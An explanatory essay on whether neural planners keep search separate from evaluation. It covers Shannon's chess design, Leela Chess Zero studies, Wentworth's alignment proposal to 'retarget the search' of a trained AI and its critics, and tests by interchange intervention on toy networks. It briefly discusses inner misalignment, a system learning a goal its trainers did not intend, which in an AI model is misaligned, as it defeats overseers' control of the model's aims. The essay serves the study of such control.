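# Measuring how far a neural network's search is separate from its evaluation

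## Search, evaluation and the question of whether a network keeps them apart

A planner works out where its possible actions lead and picks the action whose outcome best serves a goal. Chess programs and route finders are planners that people wrote by hand. Some neural networks also plan, although nobody programmed them to. Training adjusted millions of numerical weights until the network played or navigated well, and a form of planning emerged. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have begun to find such planning and analyze its parts.

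Search is the part of a computation that generates possible actions and predicts where they lead. Evaluation is the part that scores predicted outcomes by how well they serve a goal. If a network stores its predictions and its goal in separate places, an engineer could change the goal without changing the predictions. This edit, called retargeting, would produce a planner that pursues a different goal with the same skill. If the same numbers encode both the predictions and the goal, there may be no separate goal to edit.

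Measuring how far a network separates search from evaluation is more useful than deciding whether it does, because the yes-or-no answer can change with how the network is described. People discussing retargeting still tend to ask the yes-or-no question.

### A chess program in separate pieces

In a hand-written program, the division between search and evaluation is easy to see. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) splits the work into nine subprograms and a master program. T0 takes a position and a move and returns the resulting position. T1 to T6 list the moves open to each kind of piece, and T7 assembles the list of all legal moves. T8 takes a position P and returns a score, f(P).

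Shannon's rough version of the score is White's total minus Black's. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that no other gain can make up for losing it. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each available move adds a tenth.

The master program, T9, tries each White move, scores it on the assumption that Black will choose the lowest-scoring reply, and plays the move with the highest score. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so T9 plays the first.

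T0 to T7 are the search, T8 is the evaluation, and T9 connects them. The search and the evaluation each do something recognisable without the other. With T0 to T7 alone, the machine can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. Changing the coefficients in T8 changes the machine's style of play but not the move generator. If f(P) were replaced with a count of White's pawns, the program would hoard pawns, and T0 to T7 would not need to change.

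Even in this simple case, part of the prediction depends on the evaluation, because T9 uses f to predict Black's reply. If f rewarded keeping pawns, the program would predict that its opponent would fight over pawns, even if the opponent was playing for mate.

Modern chess engines have kept search and evaluation separate. In August 2020, the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, added a small neural network as an alternative to their hand-made scoring function. Either function could supply the values for the same search, so the developers could replace the evaluation without rebuilding the search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The search kept the same goal, though, since both functions estimate who is winning.

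### A chess network without labelled pieces

A network that learns chess from end to end has no parts labelled "search" or "evaluation". The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Its network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In normal play, a hand-written search program runs the network thousands of times, but researchers can switch that program off and study the network in a single pass.

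Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela looks ahead. Leela processes each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could overwrite its internal numbers for one square at a time. When they did this for the square where the third move of the best line would land, the odds of the right first move fell, on average by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. They also trained a simple classifier on Leela's internal numbers that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to board states up to seven moves ahead and to several alternative lines, though the results varied widely between positions.

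Leela does some search, but its two outputs don't separate search from evaluation. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move and the value head predicts the result of the game, but both use the same 15 layers. The policy also appears to have biases of its own. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move choice from every layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. In 97.0% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela finally chose. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and steering the network away from its late-layer bias toward safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

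Something other than the value head was therefore scoring moves, and it acted through the same activations that carry the look-ahead. The two may still be separable, because the same activations can encode two quantities that a suitable edit could change independently. But nobody can locate the evaluation just by reading the labels on the architecture diagram.

### Wentworth's proposal

The question became practically important with a proposal in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that with good enough interpretability tools one could skip most of the elaborate schemes then under discussion and "just retarget the search". One would find the AI's internal concept for what it should aim at, such as what the user intends, and find its internal search process, then rewire the search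 or set its input so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that the world has natural summaries that many different learners will come to use. On this assumption, the AI ends up with a usable concept of the chosen target. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the system. Here Wentworth relied on an argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training favours compact solutions, and that learning to search for answers instead of storing them all is a compact way to do well on many varied tasks.

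A longer post from the same month, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that scores well on that goal. Such a process is retargetable because it can be given another goal. The definition therefore builds in the separation between search and evaluation, since a planner with no place for a goal to go in does not fit it, however far ahead the planner looks.

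Wentworth thought that success would remove the "inner" alignment problem, which is the risk that a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The "outer" problem of choosing a good goal would remain. Wentworth also doubted that the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expected that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed.

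Commenting on Wentworth's longer post, Ivan Vendrov objected to the compactness argument. He replied that standard training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions, and that if large models had compact solutions, people should have been able to shrink them far more than they could. Vendrov still thought inner search more likely than he had before, because of Wentworth's points about heuristics.

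### The dispute over heuristics

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides where a search looks, and every powerful planner needs one. Shannon calculated that examining every line three moves deep for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at a microsecond each. He therefore proposed a function h(P, M) to decide whether move M in position P was worth exploring. It would give high values to checks and captures and low values to most other moves. This function is part of the search, but its values are based on what matters for winning at chess.

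Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a version of this point in the comments under Wentworth's proposal. A network limited to 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and choose the best, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it considered. If all ten plans are for winning at chess, changing the criterion for choosing among them will not produce a good plan for anything else.

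Wentworth answered that Shah was picturing search as guess and check, and that good search algorithms do not work that way. A*, a standard route-finding method, extends the partial routes that look most promising, judging them by an estimate of the distance left. One can produce that estimate mechanically by relaxing the problem. For example, if one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, and the length of that line can guide the search through the real maze. This works for any start and any exit. Wentworth claimed that heuristics generally depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar benefits from finding a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a visit to the cinema.

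Shah distinguished a system that calls a search routine on subproblems from one that is a single large search for one goal. He asked why training the second kind, which rewards only that goal, would not build in heuristics specific to it. Wentworth had the first kind in mind. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will also look for routes to San Francisco and Sacramento on the way, and can use the same routine for all of them if it accepts any destination. Retargeting the planner would change only the outermost call to that routine. Shah agreed that a network could plausibly learn such an architecture, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

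Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, illustrated the objection with the chess engine Stockfish. If someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, the search could be reused, but the heuristics that make it fast could not, because they estimate whether a move is likely to win. The tables of solved endgames would also be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

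The endgame tables support Xu's point. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, when the engine has to search a position that the tables cover, it first selects the moves that preserve the win or the draw, then searches only those. The goal therefore shapes the list of candidate moves before the evaluation scores any of them. If someone replaced the scoring function with a pawn counter but left the tables connected, the engine would try to keep as many pawns as possible, but it would never search a losing move in these positions, even if that move kept the most pawns.

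Wentworth largely accepted Xu's point for specialised systems but replied that an AI general enough to be a threat must have methods that carry over to new tasks. Another commenter added that a retargeted AI only needs to perform well enough. Xu expected the loss in performance to be too large for that, closer to the gap between an older generation of learning methods and modern ones than to a factor of ten.

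The two sides disagree about how much of the knowledge that steers a search survives a change of goal, and neither had measured it. The straight-line estimate in the maze survives because the program recomputes it for whatever exit it is given, while Shannon's preference for checks does not, because he fixed it for one goal. A trained planner could contain any mixture of these two kinds of knowledge, and whether the proposal is likely to work depends on the proportions.

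### Activations, bases and causal models

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, combines them using learned weights, and outputs a number called its activation. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

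Locating a point requires directions to measure along, and a set of directions that is enough to locate every point is a basis. The obvious basis has one direction per unit. Suppose a layer of two units has activations 3 and 1. Measuring along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead gives about 2.83 and 1.41. Both pairs describe the same state, and one can convert either into the other without loss. A concept that appears as a single number in one basis may be spread across several in another. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) see no reason to assume that a network devotes separate neurons to separate concepts, since one neuron can play several roles.

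*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each that determines its value from the values of the others. A network already fits this definition, with every unit a variable and the weights supplying the mechanisms, but it is too large for anyone to learn much from. Researchers want a second causal model that behaves as the network does but has only a handful of meaningful variables. For a planner, one of these should be a goal variable, which represents what is wanted and which researchers can change while the predictions stay fixed.

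An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Everything downstream is then computed from the new value, while everything upstream stays the same. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Given the inputs 0 and 1, its two hidden units (units between input and output) take the values −0.34 and 0.94. The output stage adds them and subtracts 1.8 to get −1.2, which means "false" because it is negative. Holding the first hidden unit at 1.34 raises the result to 0.48 and changes the answer to "true". Observation alone could show only that the unit's value and the answer are correlated, but the intervention shows that the answer depends on that value.

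### Two toy planners

Two very small planners illustrate the problem. An agent stands at a fork where one branch leads to a red item and the other to a blue one. The layout *m* is +1 if the left move leads to the red item and −1 if it leads to the blue one. The goal *g* is +1 if red is wanted and −1 if blue is. The network receives both numbers as input.

Search, in this world, predicts what each move leads to: the left move to item *m* and the right move to the other item, −*m*. Evaluation scores an item by multiplying it by *g*, which gives +1 for the wanted colour and −1 for the unwanted one. The left move therefore scores *m* × *g* and the right move −*m* × *g*. Picking the higher score gives the rule for the right action:

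*a* = *m* × *g*, where +1 means left and −1 means right.

The separate network has two hidden units, one storing *m* and the other *g*, and its output stage multiplies them. The merged network has a single hidden unit, which stores the product, and its output stage passes it on. The two designs differ only in whether the multiplication happens after the hidden layer or before it. Ordinary network units can do the multiplication because, when *m* and *g* are each +1 or −1, their product equals |*m* + *g*| − 1.

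| Layout *m* | Goal *g* | Hidden units, separate network | Hidden unit, merged network | Action, separate network | Action, merged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (left is red) | +1 (red wanted) | +1, +1 | +1 | +1 (left) | +1 (left) |
| +1 (left is red) | −1 (blue wanted) | +1, −1 | −1 | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |
| −1 (left is blue) | +1 (red wanted) | −1, +1 | −1 | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |
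| −1 (left is blue) | −1 (blue wanted) | −1, −1 | +1 | +1 (left) | +1 (left) |

The four rows cover every possible input, and the networks choose the same action in each, so no behavioural test could distinguish them.

The two networks work quite differently inside. In the separate network, holding the second hidden unit at −1 makes the agent go for blue whatever the layout, and leaves the prediction in the first unit intact. The merged network's goal can't be set this way, because its hidden unit is −1 both when left is red and blue is wanted and when left is blue and red is wanted. Holding that unit at −1 makes the agent go right every time, regardless of which colour is there.

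### What the yes-or-no question leaves open

Whether search and evaluation are separable in these two networks seems easy to answer, yes for one and no for the other, because the description of the networks has already settled several matters, starting with which variables count. The answer above took *m* and *g* as the variables to look for. Someone whose causal model had a single intermediate variable, the score of the left move, would find it in both networks and see no difference between them. The choice is harder with real planners because there is no agreed definition of search. *Searching for Search* says that there are clear examples, but that the general class is much larger and more flexible than they suggest. Wentworth defines search as taking in a goal and producing a plan, which seemed too broad to the commenter Oliver Sourbut because it appears to include solving a least-squares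 problem by inverting a matrix.

The measured separation also depends on the choice of basis. A third network could have two hidden units that hold (*m* + *g*)/√2 and (*m* − *g*)/√2. Neither unit stores the goal by itself, so inspecting them one at a time would suggest that the network mixes everything. Measuring along the diagonals recovers *m* and *g* separately, just as in the separate network.

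The range of inputs also matters. If red is wanted in every test, *g* is always +1, and the merged network's hidden unit equals *m* exactly. The unit then looks like a pure prediction of where the left move leads, and only a test that varies the goal can show otherwise. Studies of large networks have to restrict their inputs too. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

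The last omission is how much error to allow. Geiger, Wu and colleagues observe that a simple causal model rarely matches a trained network perfectly, so we can only usefully answer "yes" if we tolerate some mismatch. Suppose the first unit of the separate network holds *m* + 0.1*g* instead of *m*. Its values are now 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, so a precise reading reveals the goal, although the unit was supposed to hold only the prediction. Yet the product of the two units keeps the right sign in all four cases, even after someone flips the goal unit by hand. The network therefore fails a strict test of separation but is separate enough for an engineer who wants to retarget it.

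## Stating the claim of separation so that it can fail

The claim that a network separates search from evaluation is worth testing only if some result would count against it. The separate and merged networks at the fork behave identically, so that result cannot come from observing their behaviour.

Larger agents raise the same difficulty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, and the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The recorded moves could result either from an evaluation that gives keys some value of their own or from a search that wrongly predicts that the model needs a key to reach the goal.

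### One policy, many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the difficulty is general. They wrote about inferring human preferences from behaviour, but their proof applies to any agent. A policy π gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every action in every state. A planning function *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent if *p*(*R*) = π. Here *R* is the evaluation, and *p* contains both the search and the step that chooses an action from the scores.

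Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits. One only has to choose a *p* that ignores what it receives and always returns π. For an agent at the fork that always goes to the red item, at least five pairs fit:

| Reward function *R* | Planning function *p* |
|---|---|
| Red +1, blue −1 | Choose the highest score |
| Red −1, blue +1 | Choose the lowest score |
| 0 for everything | Go to the red side, whatever the reward |
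| 1 for the move the agent in fact makes, 0 for the other | Choose the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for the move the agent in fact makes, 0 for the other | Choose the lowest immediate reward |

Someone who relied on the second row to help this agent would bring it blue items. The third row puts everything into *p* and leaves the evaluation empty. The fourth puts everything into *R*, leaving *p* nothing to predict. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with almost any boundary between search and evaluation.

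Watching the agent for longer would not shorten the list, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Arghal and colleagues list stronger assumptions under which behaviour can identify a goal: the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly, and the observer is free to design new environments for it. But the assumption of perfect maximisation fixes *p* in advance, so it rules out the second and third rows without any observation.

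### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

Choosing the simplest pair that fits does not reliably rule out the degenerate pairs in the last three rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given a program for any fitting pair, a few extra lines apply *p* to *R* to produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of those degenerate pairs. The shortest programs for the degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes little code, so a pair and its opposite are about equally simple. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, since one could always invent a language that produces the intended pair from a single character.

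Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the pair people would regard as correct is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify how strongly every bias acts. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so someone has to add the rest as assumptions.

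This part of the case is weaker, because a pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce a complex policy. Every pair that generates the policy contains more information than the policy does, so pointing this out about one pair doesn't help. However, the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and a tie in complexity between a goal and its opposite is enough to make simplicity useless for choosing between them.

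### What access to the internals adds

Behaviour reveals a good deal about an agent that accepts goals as input. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is competent at enough goals, its policy determines a model of its environment. The paper's algorithm offers the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals, and the agent's action shows which goal it is more likely to reach. For example, suppose an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to 101 successive sub-goals. If an action leads to some state half the time, the algorithm estimates that probability to within about 0.075.

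The same method works at the fork. Setting the goal to red makes the action equal to *m*, which shows where red is. But this works on both networks, including the merged one, whose hidden unit never holds *m* by itself. So recovering a world model from the policy shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the network stores it separately from the goal.

Finding that out requires changing something inside the network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply a standard from the philosophy of science on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Probing alone does not meet this standard. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and it might read the goal from activations that have no effect on the action. Millière and Buckner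 compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. The pond does not use the word, even though it can be decoded. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined probes with interventions to study a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Interventions can eliminate some of the five pairs. If changing one internal variable makes the agent pursue blue in every layout, that rules out an agent that goes to red whatever the reward. Interventions don't eliminate the pair with reversed signs. A variant of the separate network could store −*g* in its second unit and choose the move with the lower score. We could describe that network as seeking red and maximising, or as seeking blue and minimising. An engineer can retarget it without choosing between these descriptions, because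 flipping the unit sends the agent to the other colour under either one.

Even complete access to a network's weights does not show which activations hold the goal, so researchers have to propose an answer. Because of problems like this, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That fit is still worth measuring if researchers write the model down beforehand, compare it with rival models and choose tests on which it could fit badly.

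### Three causal models of a planner

Three models cover the main possibilities. Each takes the layout and the goal as inputs and outputs the action, but they differ in the steps between input and output.

In the separated model, the layout determines the predicted outcome of each move. The goal input sets a goal variable. Predictions and goal meet only when the network scores the outcomes:

layout → predicted outcomes → scores → action
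goal input → goal variable → scores

If the goal changes while the layout stays fixed, the goal variable and the scores should change, but the predicted outcomes should not. The action should change whenever another move serves the new goal better. A single setting of the goal variable should also make the network pursue the new goal in every layout.

In the merged model, a single variable is both plan and score:

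layout → plan-and-score → action
goal input → plan-and-score

The same change of goal should alter this variable, and everything between the inputs and the action may change. As in the merged network, no single setting of this variable amounts to a new goal.

In the heuristics model, the network has a separate rule for each goal. Every rule recommends a move, and the goal input determines which recommendation the network follows:

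layout → rule for red → action
layout → rule for blue → action
goal input → which rule is in control → action

With the layout fixed, changing the goal from red to blue should leave both rules' recommendations unchanged and transfer control from one rule to the other. If the new goal is a green item and the agent has no rule for green, no suitable rule can take control, and the agent should fall back on an old habit or act haphazardly.

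For a layout with red on the left, changing the goal from red to blue has these effects:

| Causal model | What stays the same | What changes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | Prediction that left leads to red and right to blue | Goal variable and score of the left move, both from +1 to −1 | Left to right |
| Merged | Nothing | Plan-and-score, from +1 to −1 | Left to right |
| Heuristics | Red rule recommends left, blue rule recommends right | Rule in control, from red to blue | Left to right |

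The last column does not help distinguish the models. The separated and heuristics models are especially easy to confuse, since both contain a component that does not depend on the goal, but they differ in how errors spread. If an experimenter reverses the variable that represents where red lies in the separated model, the agent will go the wrong way whichever colour it is after, because both pursuits use the same prediction. In the heuristics model, reversing the output of the red rule disrupts only the pursuit of red.

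A network that solves mazes may be an example of the heuristics model. During training, the cheese it had to reach was always in the top-right corner region. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese elsewhere and found that the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The maze therefore has some influence on which target the network goes to. These results don't show whether the network has a separate rule for each target or uses one route-finding process for both, and only separate rules would fit the heuristics model.

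### A partial separation that can be written exactly

A planner can also separate its goal from its predictions and still be unable to plan again when the goal changes. The clearest case is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. It describes a state by the states that follow it under a fixed policy.

Let *P* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and let *r* list the reward in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of each state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected after one step, after two steps and so on:

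*V* = *r* + γ*Pr* + γ²*P*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …)*r* = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*r*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix *M* = (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹ contains the predictions, because each entry is the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits counting for less. The goal is in *r*. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has stored *M* can recompute all the values immediately when the rewards change.

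An agent begins in a start state with one exit to the left and one to the right, and the episode ends after it reaches either. Its policy is to always go left, and γ = 0.9. The row of *M* for the start is (1, 0.9, 0), since the agent is at the start now, will be on the left one step later and never gets to the right. With a reward of 1 on the left, *r* is (0, 1, 0) and the start has the value 0.9. If the reward moves to the right, *r* becomes (0, 0, 1) and the formula gives 0, which is correct for the old policy because it now gets no reward. The best policy goes right and has the value 0.9, but computing that value requires a different row, (1, 0, 0.9), which the agent has not stored. Evaluation can be swapped here, but the formula does not choose new actions, because *P* contains the old choices.

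The agent could repair this simple case by comparing the two exits, whose values are now 0 and 1, but that fails when the reward lies behind a second choice. Suppose the right exit leads to another fork, where the old policy also goes left, and the reward is to the right of that fork. The old predictions give the second fork a value of 0, so both first moves appear to be worth 0, although going right twice is worth 0.9² = 0.81. To discover this, the agent has to search, reconsidering the later choice and updating its predictions.

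Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to worlds with too many states to list. They describe each step by a vector of features φ and write its reward as φ · *w*, where the weights *w* express how much each feature matters. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of φ when the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy. The value of the action is ψ · *w*.

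Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that may be hungry or thirsty. If moving left yields one unit of food and moving right yields one unit of water, then ψ, with no discount on the first step, is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right. The animal goes left when it is hungry, with *w* = (1, 0), and right when it is thirsty, with *w* = (0, 1). Changing the goal changes the action here because the animal has no later choices to make. For longer tasks, they store successor features for several policies and choose the action that scores highest under any of them. When the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, but its predictions still come from policies learned for earlier goals.

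The form of the reward also limits which goals it can express. If temperature is the only feature, *w* can reward higher or lower temperatures, but not staying near 20 degrees. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke, 2021) removes this restriction by learning how probable the features are, so an agent can re-evaluate its old policies for rewards of any form.

How much these stored predictions help depends on how far the best policy changes. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested this in a 10-by-10 grid in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the start and the goal by one cell, keeping the stored predictions worked much better than relearning them. In another test, they moved the goal to a different corner. An agent that took random actions 30% of the time then reached the limit of 200 steps per episode and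 failed to adapt. It did adapt if it began exploring almost at random after every change, and its episodes then averaged 34.5 steps, compared with 99.5 for a method that stored only action values. Wentworth and Shah disagreed about how much of a planner's knowledge survives a change of goal, and in this agent the amount depended on the new goal.

### Choosing inputs that separate the models

Following Edward Tolman's experiments with rodents in mazes, psychologists have long used two tests to find out whether an animal plans. In a revaluation test the reward changes, and in a detour test a barrier closes a route. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues showed in simulations that the successor representation can adjust to a changed reward but cannot handle many changes in where actions lead,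 because *M* still contains the old routes. An experimenter who changes only the goal may therefore mistake stored predictions for a search that works out routes afresh.

Goal and layout must also vary independently. Suppose the wanted color at the fork, red or blue, is always on the left. Then *m* always equals *g*, so the two units of the separate network hold identical numbers, and we can't tell from those numbers which unit is the prediction. The merged network's unit stays at +1, and the agent always goes left.

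Using all four combinations removes this problem, but it also matters which inputs the experimenter pairs. A natural test is to run a network on one input after replacing the value of its supposed goal unit with the value from a run on another input. Suppose both inputs have red on the left, but red is wanted in the first and blue in the second. The copied value is then −1 in both networks and both agents turn right, so the merged network and the separate one both pass the test.

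A better second input has the blue item on the left and blue as the goal. The separate network's goal unit is again −1, and copying it into the first run sends the agent right, to the blue item. The merged network's unit is +1 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the agent still goes left to the red item. This pair of inputs distinguishes the two networks because the second run differs in layout as well as goal, even though the agent went left in both original runs.

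For many networks, no such pair exists. A network trained only to win at chess trains on thousands of positions, always with the same objective. If it has a goal variable, that variable never changes, so there is no other value to copy. The goal may instead be part of the weights, as Shannon's piece values were constants in his program. Comparing runs of such a network can show that it predicts outcomes, but not that its goal could change while its predictions stayed intact.

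Training on one objective can also discard distinctions that another would require. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a grid in which moving right is always the best action. A representation that only has to maximise reward can treat every position as the same state, whereas one that has to predict future reward must keep the columns apart. If the task changes so that the agent has to step left in one column, only the second representation can be reused, because the first doesn't distinguish that column from the others.

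### Moving the goal object and changing the objective

Researchers often can't vary the objective, so they vary the position of the goal object instead. For example, Arghal and colleagues swapped the agent's starting square with the goal square and found no significant difference in performance. The objective was still to reach the goal square, so the swap changed only the layout. It tests whether the agent copes with new positions, but does not change the agent's evaluation.

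At the fork, swapping the two items changes *m*, and switching the goal to the other colour changes *g*. Either change reverses the action, so an edit that steers the agent may have altered the wrong variable.

The maze network shows how easily this can happen. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the maze, that track the cheese. In 200 test mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. They then checked whether the network's most probable action changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5 often drew the network toward the corresponding part of the maze.

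Mini and colleagues call this retargeting, but the most natural reading is that the edit changes where the network represents the cheese as being, and the network still pursues cheese. An edit that gave the network a new objective, such as avoiding the cheese, should work in every maze without adjustment. The +5.5 edit specifies a place, so the experimenter must choose the activation separately for each destination.

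The channels might instead represent a destination, which the network normally sets to the cheese's location, and a destination could count as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard raise this problem with the example of a mouse in a maze, which might be after this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or relief from hunger. Moving the cheese changes the goal if the goal variable ranges over places, but changes only the layout if it ranges over kinds of object. Anyone who claims that a network has a separate goal variable therefore has to list the variable's possible values before testing the claim. Otherwise, almost any successful steering could pass as a change of goal.

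## Testing the claim with interchange interventions

An experimenter who has listed the possible values of a goal variable still has to decide which numbers to write into the network to change it. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by hand. An interchange intervention avoids that choice by copying activations from another run of the same network in which the goal was different. The experimenter can then check whether the network behaves as the causal model predicts.

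### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a causal model and list the values of each variable. At the fork, the separated model's variables are the prediction *m* and the goal *g*, each +1 or −1.
2. Assign a part of the network to each variable. In the separate network, the first hidden unit goes to *m* and the second to *g*.
3. Choose a variable to test and draw two inputs, the base and the source.
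4. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the part assigned to that variable.
5. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded activations and let everything downstream follow from them.
6. Run the causal model on the base with the variable set to the value it has on the source, and compare its output with the network's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree, measured over many repetitions of steps 3 to 6. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Testing the network's internals therefore requires pairs of different inputs.

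### All sixteen pairs at the fork

The fork has four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Let the base be (*m*, *g*) and the source (*m*′, *g*′). When the experimenter swaps the goal, the causal model combines the base's layout with the source's goal and outputs *m* × *g*′. The separate network gives the same output, because its second unit now holds *g*′ and its first still holds *m*.

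The merged network has only one hidden unit, so only that unit could hold the goal. On the source input, its value is *m*′ × *g*′, and after the swap this product becomes the action. The product equals *m* × *g*′ only when the two inputs have the same layout.

| Source compared with base | Pairs | Causal model predicts | Separate network | Merged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout, same goal | 4 | Same action | Same action | Same action |
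| Same layout, other goal | 4 | Opposite action | Opposite action | Opposite action |
| Other layout, same goal | 4 | Same action | Same action | Opposite action (wrong) |
| Other layout, other goal | 4 | Opposite action | Opposite action | Same action (wrong) |

The separate network scores 16/16 and the merged network 8/16. With two possible actions, guessing would score 8/16 on average. A swap with no effect would also score 8/16, because half of the sources have the same goal as the base and so should leave the action unchanged. An IIA of 50% on a two-way choice is therefore no evidence for the causal model.

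Swapping the prediction instead of the goal gives the same two scores. The correct action is now *m*′ × *g*, which the separate network always produces and the merged network produces only when the goals agree.

The coarser causal model, with only the score of the left move between input and output, does not distinguish the two networks. This variable, the scored plan, corresponds to the single hidden unit in the merged network and to both hidden units together in the separate network. Swapping in the source's values for those units makes either network produce the source's action, as the causal model predicts, so both networks score 16/16. Because the coarse model has no goal variable, these perfect scores are no evidence that anyone could change the goal by itself.

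### What an exact match requires

Geiger and colleagues define the procedure formally. An alignment divides the network's units into non-overlapping groups. Each variable of the causal model gets a group of at least one unit, and any units that match no variable go into a leftover group. The alignment also includes a function for each variable that converts the activations of its group into a value of the variable. Together these functions make up the alignment map, τ.

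An alignment translates interventions as well as states. In the separate network, holding the second unit at −1 corresponds to setting *g* to −1. Let ω be this translation, *L* the network and *H* the causal model. *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if the following holds for every intervention *i* that ω can translate:

τ(state of *L* under *i*) = state of *H* under ω(*i*)

The left side comes from intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side comes from translating the intervention first and then running the causal model. The two must always agree on every variable, so a single mismatch refutes the claim.

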